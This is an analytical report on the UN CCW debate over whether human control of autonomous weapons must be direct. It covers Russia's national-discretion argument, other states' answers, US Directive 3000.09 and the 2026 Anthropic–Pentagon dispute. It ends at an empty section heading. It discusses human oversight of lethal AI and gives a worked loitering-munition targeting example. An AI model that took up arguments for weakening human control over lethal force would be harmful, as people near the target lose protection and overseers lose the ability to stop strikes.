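# Must Human Control over Military AI Be Direct, or May States Choose Other Means?

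## What is being disputed, and what do direct and indirect control mean?

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person has activated it, can find a target and attack it without further human action. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They agree that people, and not machines, answer for the force these weapons use, but they disagree about how closely a person must be involved in each attack. In 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, put the disagreement to governments as three questions:

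- Does compliance with the law of armed conflict always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target?
- Or can people, with certain systems or in certain situations, exercise control less directly, for instance before the weapon selects anything?
- Which circumstances should decide how much control is necessary, and at what moment?

He first asked them at a session in March 2025. *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025) describes the debate there as one of the Group's most in-depth in recent years. He asked them again in an online consultation on 28 May, with a background paper on human control and the tasks these weapons perform on their own.

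### The talks, the weapons and the law

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons liable to cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which has met since November 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group works by consensus, so one objecting state can hold up a text. Its mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, is to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding beforehand whether that will be a treaty. Delegates call the Chair's successive drafts the rolling text. The July 2026 draft still required human judgement and control. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee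 of the Red Cross urged states to keep that requirement.

Diplomats call the weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). No definition is universally accepted (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets in advance. In den Bosch told the Group's 2026 session, according to a United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. On that reading, a weapon with one mode that waits for human approval and another that does not is a LAWS in both modes. A rule that a person must approve every strike would let states keep such a weapon but forbid its autonomous mode.

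The law that in den Bosch asked about is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern attacks. Distinction obliges attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. The rule on precautions obliges them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. These duties fall on people, but delegates found a passage in the background paper that seemed to have the weapon itself distinguishing targets and weighing harm. The United States and the campaign group Article 36 objected that this is the job of the person who uses the weapon.

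The campaign group takes its name from an article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires each state that has joined the Protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out this check, called a legal review, on its own weapons. In the transcript of the March 2025 session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Pakistan said these reviews are meant to prevent the development of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and that some states outside the Protocol conduct them as national policy.

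Armed forces also use AI decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action but leave the formal decision to a person. Israel's Lavender is a prominent example. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, reports that Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the Gaza war, and that operators then authorised the strikes. Such software is not a LAWS, because a person decides whether to strike, though one can fairly question whether that person controls the strike.

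### One attack, from planning to impact

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons already in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. Suppose a commander wants to disable enemy air-defence radars along a coast and has a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target.

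People began to shape this attack years before the launch. Engineers wrote the target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the software treats as a hostile radar. Testers counted how often the software mistook something else for a hostile radar, and government lawyers reviewed the weapon. On the evening before the launch, staff officers study where the radars probably are, who lives near them, and whether a nearby civilian airport uses similar equipment. The commander judges that the likely harm to civilians is not excessive and limits the mission to one strike on one type of radar, within two hours and an area of ten by thirty kilometres. An operator then launches the munition.

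At this point nobody knows which radar the munition will hit, or exactly when or where. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) treats this uncertainty as central to autonomous attacks. In its account, the planners do not set the specific time and place at which force is applied, and sensors and algorithms carry out the planners' decision by matching what is detected against the target profiles.

The munition reaches the box and circles. With a working radio link, the operator can monitor what it detects, shrink the box or call it back. After seventy minutes it picks up a signal that fits the profile (identification), chooses it over a fainter, more distant one (selection) and dives (engagement). In practice the software may identify and select in a single step. The dive lasts twenty seconds, during which an operator who is watching can still abort. If the enemy has jammed the link, only a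 device installed beforehand, such as a timer that disarms the warhead, can stop the attack. After the impact, people can investigate and change the profile or the parameters before the next launch.

Military writers describe the last part of this sequence by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon detects, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the munition reports the radar and waits for the operator to approve the attack. With a human on the loop, it dives unless the operator stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch.

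*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), divides human control more finely, into five levels. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets that the software supplies, and at the third, a person approves a target that the software has chosen. At the fourth, the person has only a limited time to veto the software's choice, and at the lowest, the software selects targets and attacks without human involvement. People use "human in the loop" for all three upper levels, though someone who approves the software's choice may have thought much less about the target than someone who deliberated about it from the start.

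All these labels describe the minutes around the strike and leave out the target profile, the tests, the box and the two-hour limit. An attack with nobody in or on the loop is called "out of the loop" whether it rests on a great deal of human work or hardly any.

### Four senses of "direct"

The meaning of "direct" is less settled than that of "the loop". In its narrowest sense, direct control means that a person operates the weapon, for example by steering a munition onto a radar. The ICRC had this sense in mind in May 2025 when it told the consultation that appropriate control does not require direct physical control at all times. Türkiye seems to have meant the same thing when it put on record at the 2026 session that the text should not be read as demanding "constant direct human control". A government that rejects direct control in this sense is rejecting little, since it is hard to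 find anyone who demands it. Even Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign and one of the stricter participants in the consultation, agreed that absolute human control is not necessary.

A human can approve each strike without steering the weapon. The Lieber Institute's article gives the example of an operator on an American destroyer in the Red Sea who launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel. The munition identifies and tracks the vessel by itself, but the operator must authorise the engagement before it strikes.

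Under supervision with a veto, the weapon strikes if the operator does nothing, and states disagree about whether such a veto is direct control. Human Rights Watch took the background paper to imply that a "kill switch", which lets an operator shut the weapon down, is a direct form of control and that pre-set parameters are an indirect one. France likewise gave deactivation as an example of "more direct" control during use. But *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Russia, in the same meeting, counted timely intervention and deactivation among the means *other* than direct control. Two governments could therefore agree on every feature of a weapon and still give the Chair opposite answers.

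The remaining sense is about time. Australia spoke of "contemporaneous" control, and Human Rights Watch argued that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it. It reasoned that the person using the weapon must judge proportionality, meaning whether the civilian harm in that attack is excessive, and that the surroundings change quickly. In the coastal example, the commander made that judgement the evening before. If a family has since parked a camper van beside the radar, the judgement is out of date, and nothing in the munition's target profile will detect the van.

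Austria told the consultation that indirect control differs from direct control in quality and does not take place exclusively before the engagement phase. On this view, the distinction is not just that indirect control comes early and direct control comes late.

One way to distinguish direct from indirect control is by what a person decides. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a known command bunker may make its last decision an hour before impact, but it has chosen that particular bunker. The commander on the coast has chosen a class of objects and left the munition to select one of them. Even if the commander made that decision five minutes before impact, it would still not be a choice of a particular radar. The edge of the box constrains the munition throughout its flight, including the dive, although nobody is making a decision at that moment. In den Bosch drew much the same distinction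 in 2026, between a particular formation that personnel have themselves identified and a category of targets within which the system determines what to engage.

States also disagree about what "control" means. The compromise phrase in the 2025 drafts is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which some delegations accepted in place of the older and stronger-sounding "meaningful human control". South Africa explained that control relates to the direct operation of the weapon throughout the targeting process, and judgement to the higher decision on when and how to use it. For Australia, control measures include design, testing and the setting of parameters, while judgement belongs to commanders and others in the chain of command. In the coastal example, South Africa would look for control in what the operator does in the final minutes, while Australia would look for much of it in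 the earlier design, testing and planning. The Republic of Korea asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase was to stay.

Human Rights Watch complained that nobody could properly answer questions about "direct" and "indirect" control without definitions, and that it was unclear whether kill switches and pre-set parameters were the only examples. The complaint was fair, but the consultation record supports a workable distinction. Control is direct when a person operates the weapon, approves each attack, or watches the attack with a real chance to stop it. It is indirect when people fix what the weapon may do, through limits, design and testing, but take no part in selecting and engaging each target. A kill switch is direct control only if somebody is watching and has time to press it. Human Rights Watch made a similar point, that the switch's value depends on how long the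 operator has to intervene. A self-destruct timer is indirect control. How long before impact people made their decisions is a separate question that applies to both kinds.

### Two claims that travel together

The dispute involves two claims. The first is that indirect control can be enough, so a weapon may attack lawfully and responsibly even if nobody operated it, approved the strike or stood ready to stop it. The second is that each state may decide for itself which forms and methods of control are enough, a view this report calls national discretion. Russia made both claims close together in May 2025, so they are easy to confuse. But a person can accept either without the other, because the first concerns what adequate control consists of and the second concerns who decides that.

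| | Each state decides what is enough | States fix the requirements together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect control can suffice | A state may rely on limits, design and testing, and judges alone which of them it needs. | A weapon may attack with nobody approving or watching, but only within limits that bind every state. |
| Direct control is always necessary | A person must take part in every attack, and each government judges what taking part involves. | A treaty requires, for example, human approval of every strike. |

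The top right-hand cell includes the ICRC's position. In May 2025, the ICRC accepted that control need not be physical or constant, and wanted states to establish it through a shared set of prohibitions and restrictions.

The bottom left-hand cell combines the view that only direct control is acceptable with the view that each government should decide for itself. A person can hold both, because people often have a firm view about the right answer and a different view about who has the authority to impose it. An army officer might believe that it is wrong for any force to kill without a human approving each strike, and still object to other governments writing that into her army's rules. But if IHL already requires direct control, as some argue, then no state may do without it, and each can choose only among operating, approving and supervising. The legal question therefore bears on both claims,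 although in den Bosch asked only about the first.

Nearly everyone in the consultation agreed that the right amount of control varies with the weapon, the target and the surroundings, but it doesn't follow that the choice has to lie with the state using the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed "if-then" rules that would settle it by law instead. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will perform its tasks. The "then" part fixes the kind of control that the law would require for each use, on a scale adapted from Sharkey's levels. Control would differ a good deal between a missile-defence gun at sea and a munition over a town, but two states in the same situation would owe the same control.

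American policy also varies control with context. A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level depends on the system and the mission, and can even differ between functions of a single weapon. The department and its commanders determine that level, whereas under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules states would have agreed on it beforehand.

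## What does Russia argue?

Russia, like the United States, wants the state that uses a weapon to set the level of human control over it. Since 2018 Russia has also argued that no international text should take that choice away from any state. In its papers for Geneva and New York, it calls human control necessary, or an important constraint on these weapons, but it objects to other states helping to decide what that control must consist of.

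### Eight years of papers

The claim goes back at least to April 2018, when Russia made it in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. Russia accepted that people should keep "a due level of human control" over autonomous weapons, but said the "specific forms and methods" should remain "at the discretion of States". It doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how "significant" human control over a machine has to be. It also argued that even an advanced system cannot work "without a human behind it", because people set its targeting functions through algorithms. But the same is true of a carelessly programmed, badly tested weapon, so having a human behind the machine can't be what separates good control from bad.

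A year later, the Russian Federation's *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) added that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to change how a LAWS operates or switch it off. Direct control first came up in these working papers in September 2021, when the Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) said that "not only direct operation can ensure effective human control over the machine". Russia had claimed national discretion three years earlier, so its view about who decides did not grow out of its view about what counts as adequate control.

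In 2022 the Russian armed forces adopted a "Concept" for developing and using weapons with AI. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability. If each state may choose its own forms of control, one would look for Russia's choices in a document like this, but Russia gave the UN only the Concept's title and year.

Russia makes this argument most fully in two submissions to the UN Secretary-General. In 2024, it responded to a General Assembly resolution on LAWS by listing eight means of human control. In 2025, it responded to another resolution, on AI in the military domain, with nearly the same passage, but replaced "LAWS" with "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies".

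This substitution matters because Russia's claim about control of LAWS covered few existing weapons, and perhaps none. In 2024 Russia defined a LAWS as fully autonomous unmanned equipment, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. A loitering munition is ordnance, so the one on the coast would probably not count. In 2018 Russia had complained that no LAWS were operating. By contrast, the head of the Defence Ministry's AI directorate told the state news agency TASS (2022) that AI is "present in all weapons". TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* reports that the armaments programme for 2027–2036 provides for wide use of AI.

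The General Assembly had asked the broader question, and Russia may just have adapted an existing text. But the list now also covers software that only advises a commander, and it isn't clear how a limit on "geographical scope" would apply to a program that ranks targets at headquarters.

The Russian Federation (2026) repeated the eight means in a June working paper on military AI. In September its delegate told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference that the Russian position "remains unchanged" and that states should decide the forms and methods of control (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at the conference in November, Russia refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the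 plan for further talks.

### Two Russian words for "control"

In the Russian original of its 2025 text, Russia argues that human *kontrol'* (checking or oversight) does not have to come only through direct *upravlenie* (operating, steering or managing). The English translations use "control" for both words, but the translators of the 2021 paper wrote "direct operation", which is closer to the meaning of *upravlenie*.

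So when Russia denies that control must be direct, it seems to have in mind the narrowest sense of the word, in which a person steers the munition onto the radar. That would explain why, in the May 2025 consultation, it counted switching a weapon off among the means other than direct control. (*Upravlenie* can also mean command, so the word alone does not settle how Russia would classify approval of each strike.)

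The word "exclusively" matters too, because with it Russia could mean that other means supplement direct operation. The 2025 English version omits the word and describes control secured "by means other than direct control", which sounds more like a replacement. The English translation of the June 2026 paper restores "exclusively". But most of the means on Russia's list don't require anyone to watch the weapon or approve anything, so the list goes further than the milder reading suggests.

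### The eight means

The table applies Russia's 2025 list to the attack on the coastal radars. In the English version, "presorting" translates a Russian word for weeding out defective items.

| Means on Russia's list | What it might be on the coast | Does it act on this particular attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability and fault tolerance | The munition shuts down safely if a sensor fails | No, it is a quality of every munition of the type |
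| Limits on types of targets | One type of radar only | Yes, if the commander sets the limit for this mission |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | Two hours, ten by thirty kilometres, one strike | Yes |
| Timely intervention and deactivation | The operator calls the munition back | Yes, while the radio link works |
| Testing in realistic conditions | Trials with jamming and civilian radars nearby | No |
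| Admitting only trained people | Only a qualified operator may launch | Only through what that person decides |
| Control of production | Inspectors check the sensors at the factory | No |
| Weeding out and disposing of defective items | The manufacturer scraps a faulty fuse | No |

Only three of the eight means of control clearly act on a particular attack: limits on targets; limits on time, area and scale; and intervention. Even a limit on targets may not do so if engineers write it into the target profile and the commander cannot change it, because it is then the same for every launch, regardless of who is near the radars that day.

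The other means make any munition more likely to do what its commander expects. This is useful because a two-hour limit won't work if the timer fails. But a munition goes through the same factory inspection whether it is launched with a two-hour limit or with none. If the radar at the civilian airport fits the target profile, a well-made munition will hit it as dependably as it would hit a military radar.

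In a separate list of ways to reduce risk, Russia includes the most demanding measure in its submission, continuous monitoring by an operator who can order an emergency end to the mission. This is direct control, but Russia says only that states "may" take such measures.

### The argument, step by step

Russia does not set out its case as a single argument, but its papers contain the following steps:

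1. International law, including IHL, already applies in full to these weapons and needs no adaptation.
2. The official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for that use.
3. People can secure control, and through it compliance with the law, by several means, and operating the weapon is only one of them.
4. "Meaningful human control" and similar phrases are not legal categories, and they politicise the talks.
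5. Therefore each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control.

Hardly anyone in the talks disputes that IHL applies. The GGE affirmed in 2018 that it "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems" (quoted in *Convergence*, a 2019 report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX). Moyes (2019), in a paper for Article 36, complained that this affirmation adds nothing, since everyone took it for granted. The disagreement is over the claim that the law needs no adaptation. When the Secretary-General asked for views in 2024, 47 of 58 submissions from states and international bodies favoured some form of prohibition or regulation, according to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots in its *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024).

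Russia partly concedes that a law can apply in full and still leave people unsure what it requires. In June 2026 it called "a unified and clear understanding" of how existing norms work in practice "a necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations. If so, it is hard to see why states would not also need a shared understanding of human control.

The step about responsibility also starts from a point of agreement, since the GGE agreed in 2018 that accountability cannot pass to machines. But holding commanders responsible for a strike they could not have foreseen does not give them control over it. Russia partly answers this objection by expecting the official to understand how the weapon works, decide whether using it is appropriate and plan its use. In 2025 Russia added that control is based on all the information available when a person decides to use force. On the coast,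 that decision came before the camper van arrived, so Human Rights Watch's objection to early decisions still stands.

Russia's most widely shared claim is that several means can secure control, and the ICRC is among those who agree. The dispute is over which means are good enough and whether international humanitarian law already requires a person to be involved in each attack.

Russia may be right that existing law does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", but states negotiate treaties partly to create new legal categories. The phrase is also no vaguer than others already in use, since IHL forbids "excessive" harm to civilians without a formula for excess, and Russia itself wrote in 2018 of a "due" level of control. Stop Killer Robots counted 36 of the 58 submissions as supporting some standard of human control.

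Russia's political worry is more persuasive. In its June 2026 paper, Russia attacked the idea of "responsible" military AI, which Western states promote, because it is unclear who judges whether a state's use is responsible, or by what criteria. Russia suspects that the leading countries would write standards that restrict others but not themselves. A vague standard is indeed easy to use against a rival. But if each state chooses its own form of control, each judges its own conduct, and Russia offers no better criteria for doing so.

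Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because states could still choose the means together, as under Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if-then" rules. Russia's comments on legal reviews suggest the missing step. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not prescribe how states should carry out their reviews or oblige them to reveal the results. Russia praises this arrangement as "flexible and effective" because it takes account of each country's circumstances and technical capabilities. Applied to human control, the same principle would let each state choose how to meet a duty set by international law.

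That principle is respectable and would make the argument valid, but it works only if the duty is clear enough to show which methods fulfil it. Austria doubted that the duty is that clear. At the September 2026 meeting, it asked for legal clarity and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

### The claim that machines make fewer mistakes

Russia also argues that automation can protect civilians better than human operators do. In its 2025 submission, Russia attributes some of the harm that weapons cause to operators' errors, their "mental or physical state" and their "moral, religious, ethical attitudes", and expects machines to reduce that harm. If this is right, requiring a person to approve each strike could bring back mistakes that the machine would have avoided. That would be a reason to accept indirect control in every country, so it doesn't support letting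 each state choose. Russia's mention of moral attitudes is also odd, because an operator's conscience may prevent a war crime, even though hatred may lead to one.

Russia offers little evidence that LAWS can outperform human operators. In 2018 it compared guided with unguided bombs aimed at the same target. This shows that guidance helps a weapon hit a target that people have already chosen, but not that software chooses targets well. In a 2019 paper Russia wrote that it "presumes" that "potential" LAWS can be more efficient than an operator. Its 2024 paper called this "common knowledge", but neither paper gives an error rate or describes a trial. In November 2024 Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on LAWS. Its delegate objected to the resolution's focus on "challenges" and "concerns" and said that such weapons could be far more effective than human operators, according to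 the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

Russia cites the combat record of existing automated systems, but it also insists that those systems are not LAWS. Mako, by contrast, argues that Russia's drone attacks in Ukraine have undermined compliance with IHL.

### Who may step in?

The 2024 and 2025 submissions repeat the 2019 sentence that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. Suppose software on a ship coordinates a dozen munitions over the coast, detects that one has drifted towards an airport and disarms it. The sentence does not make clear whether this would count as human control.

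On the most charitable reading, the upper-level control system is a higher headquarters staffed by people. The sentence begins "For these purposes" and directly follows Russia's statement that human control is an important constraint, so it would be strange for the system to be a machine. Mako likewise understands Russia to rely on commanders who plan the mission and have authority to abort it. In August 2023, according to TASS, Alexander Osadchuk, who headed the Defence Ministry's innovation directorate, said that the decision to use weapons would always belong to humans.

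Other evidence is less reassuring. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik et al., 2021) lists the Russian phrase, *sistema upravleniya*, as part of the Russian name for an "Automated Control System". The Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* reports that Defence Ministry researchers regard setting goals as a human prerogative today, but think people could transfer more "human" functions to AI as it develops.

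A machine in this role need not be alarming if it can only stop an attack, much like a self-destruct timer. But Russia's sentence covers any change in the weapon's "mode of operation", of which deactivation is only one example. Read literally, it would let software switch a weapon from waiting for an operator's approval to attacking on its own. Russia could remove the doubt by writing that people must staff the upper level, or that software there may only halt an attack. Instead, in the June 2026 paper, Russia dropped the phrase and kept "timely intervention and deactivation" without specifying who intervenes.

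### How much is enough?

Russia introduces its eight means with the words "Control can be exercised by means of", but does not say whether a government must use all eight, a few or only one. It also does not say how long a mission may last, how large an area it may cover or how reliable the weapon must be. A government could inspect its factories, test its munitions and train its operators, then launch the munitions without limits on time or area, and still claim human control by citing several items on the list.

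A more charitable reading is that states may choose among the listed methods, but all must meet the same threshold, which IHL sets. In 2024, before turning to control, Russia listed uses of LAWS that the law already forbids, including indiscriminate attacks, disproportionate attacks and attacks without precautions to protect civilians. In 2021 it wrote that limits on tasks, targets, time and area could make the weapons more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL. Control would then be enough when the people who order an attack have good reason to expect that it will comply. The commander on the coast would need the box and the two-hour limit, because without them nobody could estimate the harm to people near the radars. A missile-defence gun on the open sea might need less control.

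On this reading, Russia is not far from the ICRC on whether indirect control can suffice, but it opposes most of the terms states might use to define such a threshold. In 2025 it rejected "meaningful human control", the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", arguing that such categories have no general relation to law. Yet "increased reliability" is the first item on its own list, and in 2021 it gave predictability as its reason for limits. Russia could reply that engineers should pursue these qualities but that they make poor legal tests. An outsider would then have to judge a state's control by IHL alone, usually without seeing how the state tested or reviewed the weapon. This is because Russia considers a mandatory international mechanism for reviews unnecessary and wants any exchange of information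 to be voluntary.

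## Where do other states stand?

Most of the governments that answered the Chair's questions on 28 May 2025 agreed with Russia that human control does not always have to be direct. But according to Varella's record of the meeting, only Russia added that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

### The answers of May 2025

Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that an attack can comply with IHL without direct control. Germany expected people to exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target. Australia said that a person does not necessarily have to be in control when the weapon selects and engages a target, and that the level of control depends on the context and the type of weapon.

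France, which gave the most detail, wanted people to exercise control and judgement while they develop and program the weapon, and again when they set the rules of engagement and limit the mission in time, space and objectives. Compliance with the law would then depend on how well they had set those limits. France added that an operator must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during the mission, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as switching the weapon off where necessary and feasible.

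In the coastal example, France would presumably approve of the box and the two-hour limit, and would also want the radio link. Its position is less clear if the enemy jams the link, because the operator can then neither monitor the munition nor switch it off. Still, the French means of control overlap heavily with the Russian ones, and a munition that satisfied one government might well satisfy the other.

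Austria asked for more, saying that people must always have control, during both development and engagement. This sounds like a demand for direct control, but Austria did not limit indirect control to the time before an engagement, so the edge of the box could count as control during one. Austria might still not consider the box enough control.

Ireland and Mexico tied the degree of control to the surroundings and the target. Ireland thought that a weapon used on the open sea, where there are few civilians, might need less direct control than one used in a town. It wanted more human judgement where targets are hard to tell apart, for example where fighters mix with civilians or some fighters are trying to surrender. Ireland would prohibit any weapon that people cannot control to the degree its use requires.

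Mexico wanted people to be able to intervene when the situation on the ground changes or the software evaluates a target in a biased or unexpected way. If Mexico meant this for every attack, somebody would have to watch the munition on the coast, and the family in the camper van would have a better chance of surviving. But Mexico also accepted that the level of control could vary with the context.

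Human Rights Watch thought this reasoning was backwards and proposed that the level of human control should determine whether a context is suitable for the weapon. It also doubted that armed forces would keep a weapon away from populated areas once they had it, because weapons tend to spread and people misuse them. This is a good objection to relying on a promise about where a weapon will operate, but it has less force against a geographical limit that the operator cannot override.

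### Judgement and control

South Africa's answer came closest to requiring direct control. It used "control" for operating the weapon throughout the targeting process and "judgement" for the decision to use it, and it wanted any text to include both terms. Under these definitions, a government that accepts "human judgement and control" has agreed to keep a person involved until the strike.

Other governments distinguished judgement from control differently. The United Kingdom defined judgement as the ability to decide what to do, including where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of ensuring human intervention across the weapon's life cycle and controlling its effects. Mexico divided judgement into an evaluation of the weapon in the abstract and an evaluation of its use in a particular setting. Germany hardly separated judgement from control because it thought that people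 apply judgement when they control algorithms and operations.

In a 2018 working paper for the Group, the United States explained why it prefers the term "judgment". An operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise very little judgement, pressing the approval button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. This is a sound objection to treating approval of each strike as sufficient. But a person can also exercise judgement without having control, as when the commander on the coast has judged the mission carefully but cannot stop it when the camper van arrives.

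These differences explain some of the quarrels over the draft's wording. According to the United Nations (2025) transcript of the March session, Finland would have preferred "human involvement", and accepted "control" only with "context-appropriate" in front of it. The Republic of Korea wanted to drop "context-appropriate" and called the full phrase the "core problem" in that part of the draft.

### The American objection

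The United States joined Israel and Russia in opposing the phrase altogether. American delegates argued that no treaty or rule of customary law (law based on what states consistently do and accept as binding) makes human control a duty in itself, and that control is one way, but not the only way, to meet the duties IHL does impose. A better sensor, for instance, might spare civilians without giving anyone more control.

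In March 2025 an American delegate argued that if a computer can make a battlefield decision that saves lives, using it is more ethical than letting civilians die. Varella objected that governments once made similar claims about the precision of drones, which went on to kill thousands of civilians. The American argument does show that human control is not valuable in every case regardless of results. But it assumes that the computer decides better, which its critics doubt.

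Several supporters of the phrase, including Australia and the United Kingdom, agreed that human control is a means of complying with IHL and not a separate requirement. Australia accepted the phrase only as a compromise. The United Kingdom held that nobody can comply with IHL without being able to make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. Austria thought the absence of an existing rule was no reason to stop, because making new law is states' job and they had done it before, for example in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

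In March, Australia had asked the Chair to take the phrase out of the section of the draft that restates existing IHL. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament group that publishes Varella's reports, records that a later draft did move it to the section on obligations specific to LAWS. This suited governments that regard human control as a new rule, as well as those that only deny that it is already part of the law.

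The United States also complained that such terms were vague. It warned that states already interpret them differently, and that a standard built on them would be subjective and would change in practice "depending on the state and its policies". It wanted the Group to spell out the core rules of IHL in detail, with specific measures for carrying them out.

The complaint that each government would apply the phrase according to its own policies also counts against letting each government choose its own means of control. This is especially a problem for Russia, which called the phrase subjective and then, in the same meeting, asked for states to choose their own methods. The United States could answer that states should share one understanding of the duty but remain free to choose how to fulfil it. That view is coherent and resembles the most charitable reading of Russia's.

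The United States, however, wants this shared understanding without a treaty. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia were among the states opposing new legally binding instruments. Without a treaty, if a government ignored the agreed measures, other states could only argue that it had broken an existing obligation.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States' own standard is about as open to interpretation as the one it criticises. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon also requires a demonstration that a weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an article on Congress's proposals, Liang (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has never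 been clearly defined.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not ban weapons that attack without a person's approval, but it sets conditions for building them. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, covers any system that needs no "further intervention by an operator" to choose and attack targets after activation. Under the directive, senior officials must approve many such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also approve a modified version if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from the original's.

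Suppose the munition on the coast were American, and engineers wanted to adapt it to find and attack vehicles in towns. Officials would have to approve it again because its target and setting had changed. Requiring a new review when circumstances change is a stronger safeguard than anything on Russia's list. But officials approve a type of weapon for a range of uses, not individual attacks.

American officials do not always describe the policy this way. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If the phrase has its usual meaning, this statement conflicts with the directive's definition. But the official may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon. In that case, the munition on the coast has a human in the loop even when nobody can reach it.

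President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It called for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A commander could meet this definition without stopping a strike, for example by seeing that a munition has hit the wrong radar and changing the target profile for the next launch.

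A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rapid rewrite might cut back testing or human judgement, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026). The think tank CSIS worried instead that the directive's definition makes people think of drones and munitions, when the software directing them may soon select the targets. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the definitions. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

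Congress may settle some of this by statute. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and say more about what that involves. According to Liang, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its operation, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. This would guarantee the *option* of direct control without clearly obliging anyone to use it in each attack. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The bill was still open to change on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged stronger safeguards.

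A dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers was also largely about who sets the standard. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused contract changes that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In his June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" or disable an AI system on which the military depends. The memorandum's penalties for uncooperative companies are widely seen as a response to the dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'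 *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Anthropic wanted a stricter limit than the directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons after review, while the government held that the choice belongs to the state.

### Britain, South Korea, Israel, India and China

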